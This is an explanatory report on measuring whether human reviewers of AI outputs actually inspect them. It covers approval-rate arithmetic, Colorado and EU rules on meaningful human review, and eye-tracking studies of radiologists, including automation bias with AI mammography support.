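# Measuring whether human reviewers of AI outputs inspect what they approve

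## Why a record of approval does not show that anyone looked

In human review of AI outputs, a person must approve or reject what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. The output may be a diagnosis, a ranking of job applicants, a loan decision or a command that a program is about to run. Organisations use human review because AI systems make mistakes, and a reviewer who checks each output can stop some of them. The record of a review usually contains a name, a time and a decision, but seldom anything about what the reviewer did before deciding.

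Suppose an AI system reads a chest X-ray, finds nothing wrong, and drafts a two-line report for a radiologist to sign. The patient's file will look the same whether the radiologist opens the image, checks both lungs and compares the film with last year's before signing, or only reads the draft.

A software developer who works with an AI agent is asked to approve its actions many times an hour. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model running in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. The software around the model can include approval checkpoints, which limit how much the agent does on its own. At each checkpoint, the developer sees a permission prompt asking them to approve one action, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Most of these actions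 are harmless but a few are not, and the developer can approve any of them with one keystroke. A developer who approves prompts without reading them gives the agent more freedom than its settings suggest.

### Inspection, competence and agreement

Inspection means examining an item, and the evidence for it, closely enough that a detectable fault could change the decision. Rubber-stamping means approving without inspection.

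Whether a reviewer inspected an output depends on what they would have done if it had been wrong, and usually it was not wrong. Suppose a radiologist signed an AI's draft that was correct. The signature does not show whether the radiologist would also have signed a draft that overlooked a tumour, because a radiologist who studied the film and one who never opened it would both have signed the correct draft.

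Inspection is also separate from competence. Even a careful reviewer can miss a fault because a nodule is faint and lies behind a rib, or because one option in a long command does something the developer has never come across. So a missed fault does not prove that the reviewer was rubber-stamping. Nor do qualifications prove that a reviewer inspected the work, since an expert can sign unread reports as quickly as anyone. Inspection does require at least some understanding, though. Under the definition above, someone who reads every word and understands none of it has not inspected anything, however long they took, because no fault could have affected their decision.

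A high rate of agreement with the system also does not show whether reviewers inspected its outputs. If an AI system is right 99 times in 100, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of its outputs. Logs of permission prompts have shown approval rates of about 97%, which is about equally consistent with developers who never read the prompts and with careful developers supervising a well-behaved agent.

### Three reviewers and a thousand outputs

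We can state the problem precisely with three quantities. The catch rate, which some studies call sensitivity or the hit rate, is the share of faulty items that a reviewer rejects or corrects. The false-rejection rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects. Prevalence is the share of items in the queue that are faulty.

Three reviewers might each receive the same queue of 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty (a prevalence of 2%). Reviewer A inspects everything and rejects exactly those 20. Reviewer B reads nothing but rejects 20 outputs at random, thinking it would look bad to approve everything. Reviewer C approves all 1,000. Each of B's rejections has a 2% chance of being a faulty output, so B catches 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 faults on average, and none in about two out of three such queues.

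| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (on average) | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| False-rejection rate | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Faulty items approved | 0 | 19.6 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 100% | 96.1% | 98% |

A and B have the same approval rate, though one of them stops every fault and the other stops almost none. The reason is visible in the arithmetic. Write p for prevalence, c for the catch rate and f for the false-rejection rate. Then

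approval rate = 1 − [p × c + (1 − p) × f].

The approval rate depends on three unknowns: the share of items that are faulty (p), the share of faulty items the reviewer rejects (c), and the share of sound items the reviewer rejects. Even someone who knew that p was 2% could not calculate c from a 98% approval rate. Among 1,000 items, 20 would be faulty and 20 would be rejected, but the rejected items could be all faulty, all sound, or any mix of the two, so c could be anywhere from zero to 100%. In a live queue p is also unknown, because finding the faulty items is the reviewer's job.

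C's approval rate of exactly 100% looks more suspicious. Across 1,000 items, it would be strong evidence that C was not inspecting them carefully, but only if we knew that the queue contained faults a careful person could find. If the system had made no mistakes that week, A would have approved everything too.

Accuracy, the share of decisions that were correct, does not show whether a reviewer looked, and it can rank one who looks below one who doesn't. C is right more often than B, although neither has looked at anything, because C never rejects sound work. Suppose a fourth reviewer, D, inspects every item, catches 18 of the 20 faults and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound items, which is 49 of them. D makes 949 correct decisions against C's 980. When faults are rare, accuracy mostly measures how a reviewer treats sound items, and a reviewer who approves everything without looking gets all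 of those right. Whether D is worth having depends on how much harm an approved fault does compared with a needless rejection. Missing a cancer is fairly obviously worse than ordering an unnecessary second reading, but accuracy gives both mistakes the same weight.

### Who asks for proof

A hospital or a software firm has its own reasons for wanting to know whether it employs an A or a C, and some organisations will soon have a legal reason too. The most explicit legal requirement is in Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act covers decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care and public benefits, and applies to tools whose output "materially influences" such a decision. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), this means the output must be more than a trivial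 factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* exempts tools that only summarise or present information for a human reader, provided they produce no score, ranking or recommendation that influences the outcome.

An employer with a reviewer in place can argue that a recruiter made the decision and the score was background. The Colorado Attorney General's office responded to that argument in both versions it put out for comment in August 2026, which presumed that an output had influenced the decision if three conditions were met. The output had to be about the individual concerned; the decision-maker had to have reviewed it, or someone had to have used it to screen what the decision-maker saw; and it had to be consistent with the outcome. The organisation could then rebut the presumption with evidence.

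The Attorney General adopted the final version on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes its rule that a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the organisation using the tool looked at it before or while deciding. Once a recruiter has seen a score, the state therefore assumes that it influenced the decision unless the employer shows otherwise.

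In an example from the adopted rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the manager can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review", in the words of the rule. A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot rebut the presumption. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney also quotes, concluded that pointing to a human who "made the final call" is not enough by itself.

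Staney lists the kinds of evidence that count: that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output, had the time reasonably necessary for that review, and had the authority and subject expertise to do it. An employer can also show that it made a decision against the output.

Some of these items are harder to prove than others. Job descriptions establish authority, and qualifications establish expertise. A log can establish that the time was available, but not how the person used it. Independent review is the hardest to prove because it amounts to inspection, and an employer who has kept only a list of approvals has no evidence of it. A decision against the output is good evidence on the narrow legal point, because an output that the employer overrode can hardly have determined the outcome. But it is weak evidence of inspection, since Reviewer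 B went against the system 20 times without reading anything.

In one of the August versions, the Colorado Department of Law included a stronger example of rebuttal evidence, in which a decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before the output became available. That judgment may still be careless, but the decision-maker could not have copied it from an output they had not seen.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the organisation to send unsuccessful applicants, within thirty days, a notice describing the part that the tool and any human reviewers played. A sample notice about a scholarship includes the words "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". The draft also requires the description to be accurate, so a college that used those words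 would be claiming that a person had checked the outcome, and would need some basis for that claim.

The applicant can then ask the organisation to reconsider the decision. *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, a summary of the act by the law firm Lathrop GPM, lists the requirements for "meaningful human review" at this stage, which apply to the extent commercially reasonable. A trained person with authority to override the decision must consider the relevant primary evidence, understand the output's limitations and main factors, and not default to the system's answer. Staney reports that the adopted rules give the organisation 45 days to finish and bar AI from assisting in the review.

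It is uncertain how strictly Colorado will enforce the act and its rules. The rules had been adopted but were not yet final in early December 2026. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and organisations have 60 days to cure a violation. According to the National Law Review, a federal court stayed enforcement in April 2026 in a challenge by the AI company xAI to the earlier version of the law. Staney reports that the stay lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. The presumption bears only on whether the act covers a tool, not on whether anyone discriminated.

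Business groups wanted more time. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the Attorney General's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" was not binding and gave companies no basis for planning. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. As a fallback, it suggested staged dates, and it named meaningful human review as the high-impact duty to put first.

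California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, but they apply only where a system substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A system falls outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A company that wants to avoid the rules therefore has an incentive to claim that its reviewers meet these conditions.

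Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid this restriction by adding someone who routinely approves the machine's result without any actual influence on it. Human oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and it must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

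Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of examining the matter oneself. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the duty, which now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as those used in hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A system can comply with Article 14 even if its reviewer never looks at the output, because the article requires that inspection be possible but not that anyone measure whether it happens.

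### What could count as evidence

Researchers and auditors can find out what a reviewer did in several ways. They can track the reviewer's eyes with a camera, which can distinguish a fault the reviewer never looked at from one the reviewer looked at but didn't recognise. They can ask reviewers how they check, which is cheap but depends on memory and candour. They can also consult the review log, which automatically records what a reviewer opened, for how long, and what they decided.

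Another way to test whether reviewers look is to plant errors, which means putting known faults into the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. An ordinary approval doesn't distinguish a reviewer who looked from one who did not, but the two may act differently on a planted fault. Because the testers know where the faults are, they can also calculate the catch rate directly.

Eye tracking has been used to study expert reviewers for longer than any other method. Radiology researchers began using it decades before AI systems drafted reports, because radiologists kept missing tumours that were plainly visible when someone looked at the film again.

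## How radiologists miss what is in front of them

Researchers study why radiologists miss visible tumours by recording their gaze instead of asking them where they looked, because people remember this poorly.

### From gaze to fixations

An eye tracker estimates where on a screen a person is looking. In the textbook chapter *Visual Search*, Dev Chakraborty describes trackers that shine infrared light at the eye and measure how much reflects from the border between the iris and the white. The amount changes as the eye turns. Chakraborty's own tracker combined this measurement with the position of the head so that radiologists could lean towards the display. It recorded the screen coordinates of their gaze 60 times a second.

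Software then has to turn the coordinates into fixations, which are the pauses between the eyes' rapid jumps, or saccades. People take in detail only during fixations. In *Longitudinal anatomical attention maps for recognizing diagnostic errors from radiologists' eye movements*, Anikina, Ibragimova and colleagues classed any movement faster than 30 degrees a second as a saccade and discarded it, which left a list of fixations, each with a location and a duration. To find the dwell time on a nodule (a small round spot that may be a cancer), a researcher draws a boundary around it and adds up the durations of the fixations that fall inside. A wider boundary gives a longer dwell time, so two laboratories can get different figures from the same recording.

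A fixation also covers only a small area. Someone who stares at one word on a page can see that the rest of the page is there, but can read only a few words around that point. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) uses the term "useful field of view" for the area around a fixation within which a person can do a particular task. This area is small partly because vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze and neighbouring shapes make an object harder to identify. Attention limits it further, since people can process only a limited amount in a quarter of a second.

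The size of this field depends on what the person is looking for. For faint lung nodules, the radiologist Harold Kundel and colleagues put its radius at 3.5 degrees, or a little under 4 cm on a screen 60 cm away. Carmody, Nodine and Kundel showed viewers chest films for 300 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation, and the detection rate halved for nodules 5 degrees from where they were looking. A claim that a reader "covered" 80% of an image therefore depends on the assumed radius. Wu and Wolfe trust comparisons more, such as a finding that readers looked at more of an image under one condition than another.

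### Three kinds of miss

Kundel and the psychologist Calvin Nodine used gaze recordings to build a model of how a radiologist reads an image. In the model, the radiologist first glances at the whole image, which takes between 100 and 300 milliseconds in Chakraborty's account. That is too short for the eyes to move around the image, so the radiologist uses peripheral vision and a trained sense of what a normal chest looks like to pick out places that differ from it.

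The reader then searches, moving their eyes to those places and perhaps to others. Recognition happens if the reader notices something that needs explaining. The reader examines it with a cluster of fixations and decides whether it is suspicious enough to report. If it isn't, the reader keeps searching. A report of "normal chest" rests on many of these decisions, some of which the reader makes without being aware of them.

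A radiologist can miss a nodule at any of three stages. In a search error, the radiologist's eyes never land on the nodule. In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on, with no sign that the radiologist noticed anything. In a decision error, the radiologist looks at the nodule for a long time or keeps returning to it, but does not report it.

A search error suggests that the reader did not inspect that part of the image. With a decision error, the reader more likely inspected it and got the answer wrong, which points to a hard case or a lack of skill. Recognition errors are harder to use in judging a reviewer, because the reader's attention may have lapsed or the nodule may have been too faint to stand out.

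In the best-known early study, from 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. By Wu and Wolfe's account, about 30% of the misses were search errors. In the other roughly 70%, the clinician's eyes had landed on the nodule, and these misses were split between recognition errors (25% of all misses) and decision errors (45%). Manning, Ethell and Donovan reached a similar conclusion in *Detection or decision errors?* (2004). Their readers had looked at most of the nodules, and the average dwell time on the missed ones was more than three times the minimum that researchers associate with detection.

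Some of these experiments used a rather artificial procedure. Chakraborty describes one in which viewers had 15 seconds to search the lungs and then rated the image for disease. The tracker recorded only those 15 seconds, so it missed anything a viewer first spotted while giving the rating. In later work, radiologists searched and reported at the same time, with the tracker running throughout.

### Where to put the threshold

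As a reader's eyes move across an image, they land on a lot of tissue that the reader doesn't think about. Researchers therefore need a dwell time that separates a passing look from real scrutiny, and they can roughly estimate it from how long readers look at other parts of the image. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung cancer detection, gives typical figures for chest X-rays. Readers make 50% to 80% of their correct decisions to pass over a normal spot within a second of looking at it, but they look at 80% of the spots they report for more than three seconds. A missed nodule that a reader looked at for three seconds therefore resembles the spots that readers scrutinize.

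These figures support using a threshold but don't determine its value. Wolfe puts it at about half a second in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Chakraborty uses 800 milliseconds and calls it "somewhat arbitrary and investigator dependent". *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks* (2026) classes a miss as a recognition error if the reader fixated the target only once, for less than a second, and as a decision error if the reader fixated it several times or for at least a second in total. A miss after a single 0.9-second look would therefore be a decision error by Wolfe's threshold and a recognition error by the 2026 paper's.

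*Understanding Search and Decision Errors in Liver Metastasis Detection* (2026) classified 75 liver tumours by the type of error readers made most often when they missed them. It used a single threshold of two seconds spent looking at the tumour and counted any miss below that as a search error, even if the reader had looked at the tumour briefly. By that rule, 37 tumours had mostly search errors and 38 had mostly decision errors. Lowering the threshold to one second moved seven tumours into the decision-error group, raising its share from 51% to 60%.

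The study's main finding held up under both rules, though. Readers were better at detecting the search-error tumours in scans made with a higher radiation dose, with odds of detection 1.62 times as high under the two-second rule and 1.60 times as high under the one-second rule. The dose made no significant difference to detection of the decision-error tumours under either rule. A result like this is reasonably robust to the choice of threshold, but a statement that 45% of misses are decision errors is reliable only if it includes the threshold used.

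*Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks* adds a category to the older scheme. If an observer rated a target as not visible, the researchers counted the miss separately from errors of search, recognition and decision. An auditor would need to set aside undetectable faults in the same way, because inspection only has to catch detectable ones.

The shares of each error type also change with the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, a review of research on three-dimensional scans, reports that decision errors are the most common type on chest films, but that one study of chest CT found relatively few of them. In a virtual fly-through of the colon, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors, perhaps because the software moves the reader past everything.

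The way radiologists scroll through a scan can affect what they miss. Drew and colleagues found that some radiologists, whom they called drillers, keep their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through the stack of images in a CT scan. Others, whom they called scanners, scroll slowly and look all over each image. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* puts search errors at 60% for scanners and 30% for drillers.

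### Lungs with inserted nodules

Misses are hard to count in ordinary scans because nobody has a complete list of what was there to find. In *Characterizing Search, Recognition, and Decision in the Detection of Lung Nodules*, Rubin, Roos and colleagues (2015) therefore inserted 157 synthetic nodules, each 5 mm across, at random positions in 40 lung CTs. They tracked the eyes of 13 radiologists searching for the nodules, and counted a piece of lung as searched if the radiologist's gaze came within 50 pixels of it, or about 3 cm.

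The radiologists took 3 minutes and 16 seconds on average and searched 26.7% of the lung. The least successful found 47 of the 157 nodules and the most successful found 114. Those who searched more of the lung tended to find more, but the correlation was only moderate (0.62). The radiologists also differed in how often they reported nodules inside the area they had searched. One reported 47 of 100 such nodules, and another 103 of 124.

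In 990 of the 992 correct detections, the reader's gaze had come within 50 pixels of the nodule. Rubin and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, concluded that a nodule has a "less than 1% likelihood" of detection if the reader's gaze never comes that close.

We can use these numbers to estimate how the misses divide. With 13 readers and 157 nodules, there were 2,041 chances to find a nodule. Wu and Wolfe report that the searched part of the lung contained 75% of the nodules on average, which gives roughly this breakdown:

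| | Reported | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze came within 50 pixels | 990 | about 540 | about 1,530 |
| Gaze never came that close | 2 | about 510 | about 510 |

The reader's gaze came within 3 cm of about half of the missed nodules and never came near the others.

The researchers had scattered the nodules at random, so readers who searched 27% of the lung without guidance should have come near about 27% of the nodules, but they came near 75%. Something must have drawn their eyes towards the nodules, and most likely they had noticed them in peripheral vision.

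Radiologists may therefore have made some of the 990 detections with peripheral vision. A radiologist who notices a nodule out of the corner of an eye will normally look at it before marking it, so the tracker will record a gaze near the nodule even though they had already noticed it. Similarly, if a radiologist looks at only a quarter of a healthy lung, the recording does not prove that they would have missed a nodule in the rest, because a nodule there might have attracted their gaze.

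No single radius would solve this problem for every radiologist. In AuntMinnie's *Gaze tracking uncovers nodule detection patterns*, Rubin describes "remarkable variation" in how well radiologists detect nodules with peripheral vision and in how often they miss nodules at the centre of their gaze.

### Looking without recognising

In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe gave the most famous demonstration that radiologists can miss something they are looking directly at. They asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in five lung CTs, which averaged ten nodules each. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. According to National Geographic, the gorilla was half transparent when it first appeared, fully visible on the third slice, and gone after the fifth.

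Afterward, the researchers asked the radiologists whether they had noticed anything unusual, and finally whether they had seen a gorilla. Twenty of the 24 had not seen it. They had scrolled past it more than four times on average, and all of them saw it when the researchers showed them the image again, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*.

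Eye tracking showed that the radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices that contained the gorilla. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that 12 of the 20 looked directly at it. Wu and Wolfe put the average time on the gorilla itself at 329 milliseconds, about one fixation, and classify most of the misses as recognition errors. They think decision errors are very unlikely, since a radiologist who recognized a gorilla would probably have reported it.

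Radiologists also miss real abnormalities when they are looking for something else. This matters because they have fairly objected that gorillas do not occur in lungs, so missing one is weak evidence of how they treat disease. In a later experiment, 50 radiologists checked CT scans for lung cancer, and two thirds of them missed a breast mass 9.1 cm across in the final scan. When another 30 radiologists looked for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it. The mass was equally visible to both groups, but they were looking for different things. A reviewer can therefore inspect an item carefully for one kind of fault without inspecting it for another.

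Finding one abnormality can also make radiologists more likely to miss another. They call this satisfaction of search, after an early theory that readers stop looking once they have found something, though that theory is probably wrong, at least for chest X-rays. Wu and Wolfe describe a gaze study by Berbaum and colleagues in which readers usually kept searching and looked at the second abnormality, but still missed it. Very few of these misses were search errors, while 35% were recognition errors and 58% were decision errors.

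*Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels* concludes that fixation time is not sufficient for detecting an abnormality. It also concludes that microsaccades, the tiny eye movements people make within a fixation, can be critical when they occur while looking at the abnormality, especially if it is subtle. If this is right, two readers could look at the same nodule for the same time and take in different amounts of it.

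### Recognising without looking

Experts can also get information from an image before their eyes move. Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, and the radiologists classified about 70% of them correctly. With unlimited time, they were nearly perfect on the same images. A radiologist who stopped after that first glance would therefore make many mistakes that a longer look would prevent.

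Evans and colleagues found that radiologists who saw a mammogram for a quarter of a second could tell normal from abnormal cases better than chance, but could not locate the suspicious spot better than chance. They could still tell the cases apart better than chance when the image showed only the patient's healthy breast. Brennan and colleagues got the same result with mammograms taken three years before the cancer was apparent. In those two cases there was no lesion to fixate on, so the radiologists seem to have responded to the general texture of the tissue.

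An expert may have other reasons not to look. Chakraborty gives the example of a mammographer who found a mass in one view of a breast and did not look directly at it in the other view, possibly because they had already decided to recall the patient. Wu and Wolfe describe looking at less of the image as an important sign of growing expertise, since experts learn which places do not need checking. They compare this to not looking at the floor when searching a kitchen for a pepper grinder. It may be hard to tell from a gaze recording whether a reviewer skipped an area because they knew it didn't need checking or because they couldn't be bothered to check it.

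*Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists* (DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues, 2025) examines whether radiologists respond to nodules they fail to report. Six radiologists, averaging 9.3 years of experience, and six people with no medical training viewed 18 chest CTs. Nine scans were normal, and the other nine contained 16 nodules in total. The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules. The researchers compared each reader's gaze and pupils at the places of missed nodules with those at the same places in normal scans.

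The radiologists looked at missed nodules for an average of 228 milliseconds, compared with 175 for normal tissue, and their pupils were about 7% larger in area. Pupils widen with arousal, so DiGirolamo and colleagues concluded that the radiologists' visual systems had detected nodules that the radiologists had not consciously recognised. The untrained group showed no significant difference in either measure, so the researchers think the response comes from training.

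The effect rests on very few people, and a significant difference in one group of six but not in another is weak evidence that the groups differ. The extra time is only 53 milliseconds, and both averages are far below any threshold for a decision error. An average difference this small would do little to show whether a radiologist had detected a particular nodule.

### Can gaze flag a single miss?

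If readers linger on some of the abnormalities they miss, a computer could show them where they lingered so that they can look again. Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski tried this in 1990, and performance improved by 16% when readers took a second look with dwell-time feedback. Wu and Wolfe caution that telling people where they had looked did not help much in other settings. Such feedback also cannot help with search errors, because the reader never looked at the nodule.

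More recent systems use machine learning. In an earlier abstract, *Non-Conscious Detection of “Missed” Lung Nodules* (2023), DiGirolamo's group reported that an algorithm could locate 78% of missed nodules from gaze and pupil data, without using the scan or the radiologist's report. The abstract does not include the number of normal spots the algorithm also flagged, which matters because an algorithm can find most nodules by flagging enough spots.

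Anikina and colleagues studied real mistakes by radiologists. Four radiologists each read 1,000 chest X-rays while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, and a model learned to predict from the gaze and the image whether a reading was wrong. Its AUC was 0.79, meaning that, given one wrong and one right reading chosen at random, it gave the wrong one the higher risk score 79% of the time; guessing would give 50%. A simpler model that used only gaze reached 0.69.

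The predictor was right about roughly 75% of the 407 readings in the test set. But 173 of those 407 readings (43%) were wrong, compared with 19% of the training readings. When mistakes are rarer, a larger share of the predictor's flags are false alarms. Suppose it caught 74% of wrong readings and wrongly flagged 26% of right ones. If 5% of readings were wrong, then in 1,000 readings it would flag 37 of the 50 mistakes and 247 correct readings, so only 13% of its flags would be right.

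More looking does not necessarily mean better checking. Readings with more fixations, and with more switches between the left and right lung, were more likely to be wrong, possibly because difficult images make people look around more. Radiologists who got the diagnosis right tended to use fewer fixations and spread them more efficiently.

*Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis* (Awasthi, Le and colleagues, 2024) presents CoRaX, which uses a chest X-ray, the radiologist's report and a recording of their gaze to suggest findings that the report left out. The researchers simulated misses by removing or negating 93 findings in the reports from 271 existing readings. CoRaX restored 71 of the 93 and made nine false suggestions. However, the radiologists had seen and reported those findings. In a real search error, the radiologist never looks at the abnormality, so CoRaX would have no gaze data on it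 to use.

A later system from an overlapping team, RADAR (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond the First Read*), does not use gaze data. It runs an object detector over the X-ray and compares the regions it detects as abnormal with those the radiologist marked. If a detected region does not overlap with any of the radiologist's marks, RADAR flags it for a second look.

RADAR flagged 204 of 263 missed abnormalities, a recall of 0.78. Its precision was 0.44, so more than half of its flags, around 260, pointed to nothing the radiologist had missed. A radiologist might accept these false flags to find more disease, since each takes a few seconds to dismiss. But the flags would be poor evidence about a particular radiologist, because any given flag is more likely to be the software's mistake than theirs. Even a correct flag would not show whether the radiologist had failed to look,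 failed to recognise the abnormality or decided not to report it.

Vutukuri and colleagues simulated these misses too, by deleting one mark at random from about 30% of the abnormal images. Random deletion removes both obvious and subtle findings, but radiologists presumably miss subtle ones more often, so RADAR may well catch less than 78% of real misses. The researchers acknowledge that their simulation leaves out fatigue and prior expectations, and they have not yet tried the system with working radiologists. They suggest collecting real misses through eye tracking and double reading. That collection would also need to include readings made with an AI's answer on the screen, since the radiologists in the gaze experiments above worked without one.

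## Where reviewers look when an AI has already answered

Researchers have begun to track radiologists' eyes while an AI system's answer is on the screen. In one breast-screening experiment, radiologists caught far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they could see its answers than when they couldn't. Their eye movements were almost the same in both cases.

### Cancers the AI missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader interpreted 60 mammograms (breast X-rays) without help. Six weeks later, they interpreted the same 60 with Lunit's commercial AI system, which outlined suspicious regions and scored them out of 100. An eye tracker recorded where they looked in both rounds.

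The researchers deliberately included many mammograms that the AI had got wrong. Forty of the 60 cases had cancer, which the AI had marked in 26 and missed in 14. Of the 20 without cancer, the AI had wrongly flagged 14 and passed six.

On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI (ten cancers) to 39% with it (five or six). Their fixation rate on the same mammograms changed much less, from 0.47 a second without the AI to 0.44 with it, or from about 14 fixations to 13 over half a minute. An auditor with only the gaze recordings would have seen readers working about as hard as before, and would have had no reason to suspect that their catch rate on these cancers had nearly halved.

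In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes Taib and colleagues, who think that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and missed cancers as a result. The radiologist Filippo Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism". That seems too strong, because the fixation rate fell by about 6%, while sensitivity fell by 45% of its starting value. A single lost fixation could matter a great deal if it would have landed on the tumour, but a rate averaged over the whole reading doesn't show where the lost fixations would have landed.

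The readers may instead have looked at the tumours for as long as before but decided they were harmless because they saw no outline. Those misses would be decision errors, which a fixation rate cannot distinguish from search errors. Dwell time on each missed tumour could distinguish them. *What do experts look at and what do experts find* (Wolfe, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used it to classify misses on mammograms.

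The rate itself also seems too low. At 0.47 fixations a second, each lasting a little over half a second, the readers would have spent only about a quarter of their time fixating. People's eyes are normally still for most of the time they look at an image, so the count probably left out many fixations. This is another reason to give little weight to a difference of 0.03.

Even on the 14 healthy mammograms that the AI wrongly flagged, the readers' median specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly passed, rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of these cases, in which the AI outlined three regions with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious there when working alone, but only two did with the AI. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. Across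 the falsely flagged cases, the average fixation also shortened slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds.

### The order of the rounds and the choice of cases

All ten readers worked without AI first, so the results may partly reflect something else that changed over the six weeks. Remembering cases should have helped the readers find cancers in the second round, so memory probably doesn't explain their lower sensitivity. A growing reluctance to call women back for more tests is harder to rule out, because it would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as Taib and colleagues found. Detection can also decline for reasons unrelated to AI, and *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* examines such declines in experiments with many abnormal images.

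Taib and colleagues report that fixations changed only where the AI was wrong. Boredom or practice should have affected every kind of case, so the gaze data are some evidence against those explanations. But the AI had correctly passed only six mammograms, too few to rule out a change in such cases. A better design would have had half the readers start with the AI. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, also had radiologists read without AI first and with it six weeks later, so their design has the same weakness.

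The cases were also very unlike those in real screening. Two thirds of the women had cancer, compared with about 0.4% of a North American screening population, a figure Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes from the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe. Of the 20 cases with a negative AI result, 14 had cancer, whereas in a real clinic nearly every woman the AI passes is healthy.

The 32-point fall in sensitivity therefore applies only to cancers the AI misses, not to screening as a whole. Among 10,000 women with a cancer rate of 0.4%, 40 would have cancer. If the AI missed four of those, a 32-point fall would mean the reader detected 1.3 fewer of them on average, but the AI might help the reader find more than 1.3 extra cancers among the other 36.

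Readers might rely on the AI more in a clinic than they did in the experiment, because it would so rarely be wrong. The radiologist Paola Clauser, whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might not notice if its performance changed after a software update. Wolfe adds that misses become more common as prevalence falls. But the readers in the experiment had little experience with AI support, and they might learn with practice when to distrust it.

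### A narrower search that found more

Radiologists can also perform better while looking at less of an image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked 12 screening radiologists as they read 150 mammography examinations with and without AI. Half of the examinations showed cancer. The AI system gave each examination a risk category, and the radiologist could switch on markers over suspicious regions.

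| Average per radiologist | Without AI | With AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | Yes |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | No |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | No |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | No |

With AI, the radiologists were better at telling cancers from healthy breasts, as measured by AUC, although the separate gains in sensitivity and specificity could have been due to chance. They spent a second longer on the lesions and covered less of the rest of the breast. Even without AI, they covered only about a ninth of it, counting everything within 2.5 degrees of a fixation. With AI, coverage fell by 14% in relative terms while detection improved. That fall was larger than the 6% drop in fixation rate in Taib's experiment, though the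 two measures are not strictly comparable.

*Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a summary of the research, reports that the proportions of search, recognition and decision errors did not change significantly with AI. This is weak evidence that the proportions stayed the same, because there were only 165 misses to classify without AI and 115 with it. The misses also include both cancers the AI had marked and cancers it had not. If readers made more search errors on the unmarked cancers and fewer on the marked ones, the overall proportions might barely change.

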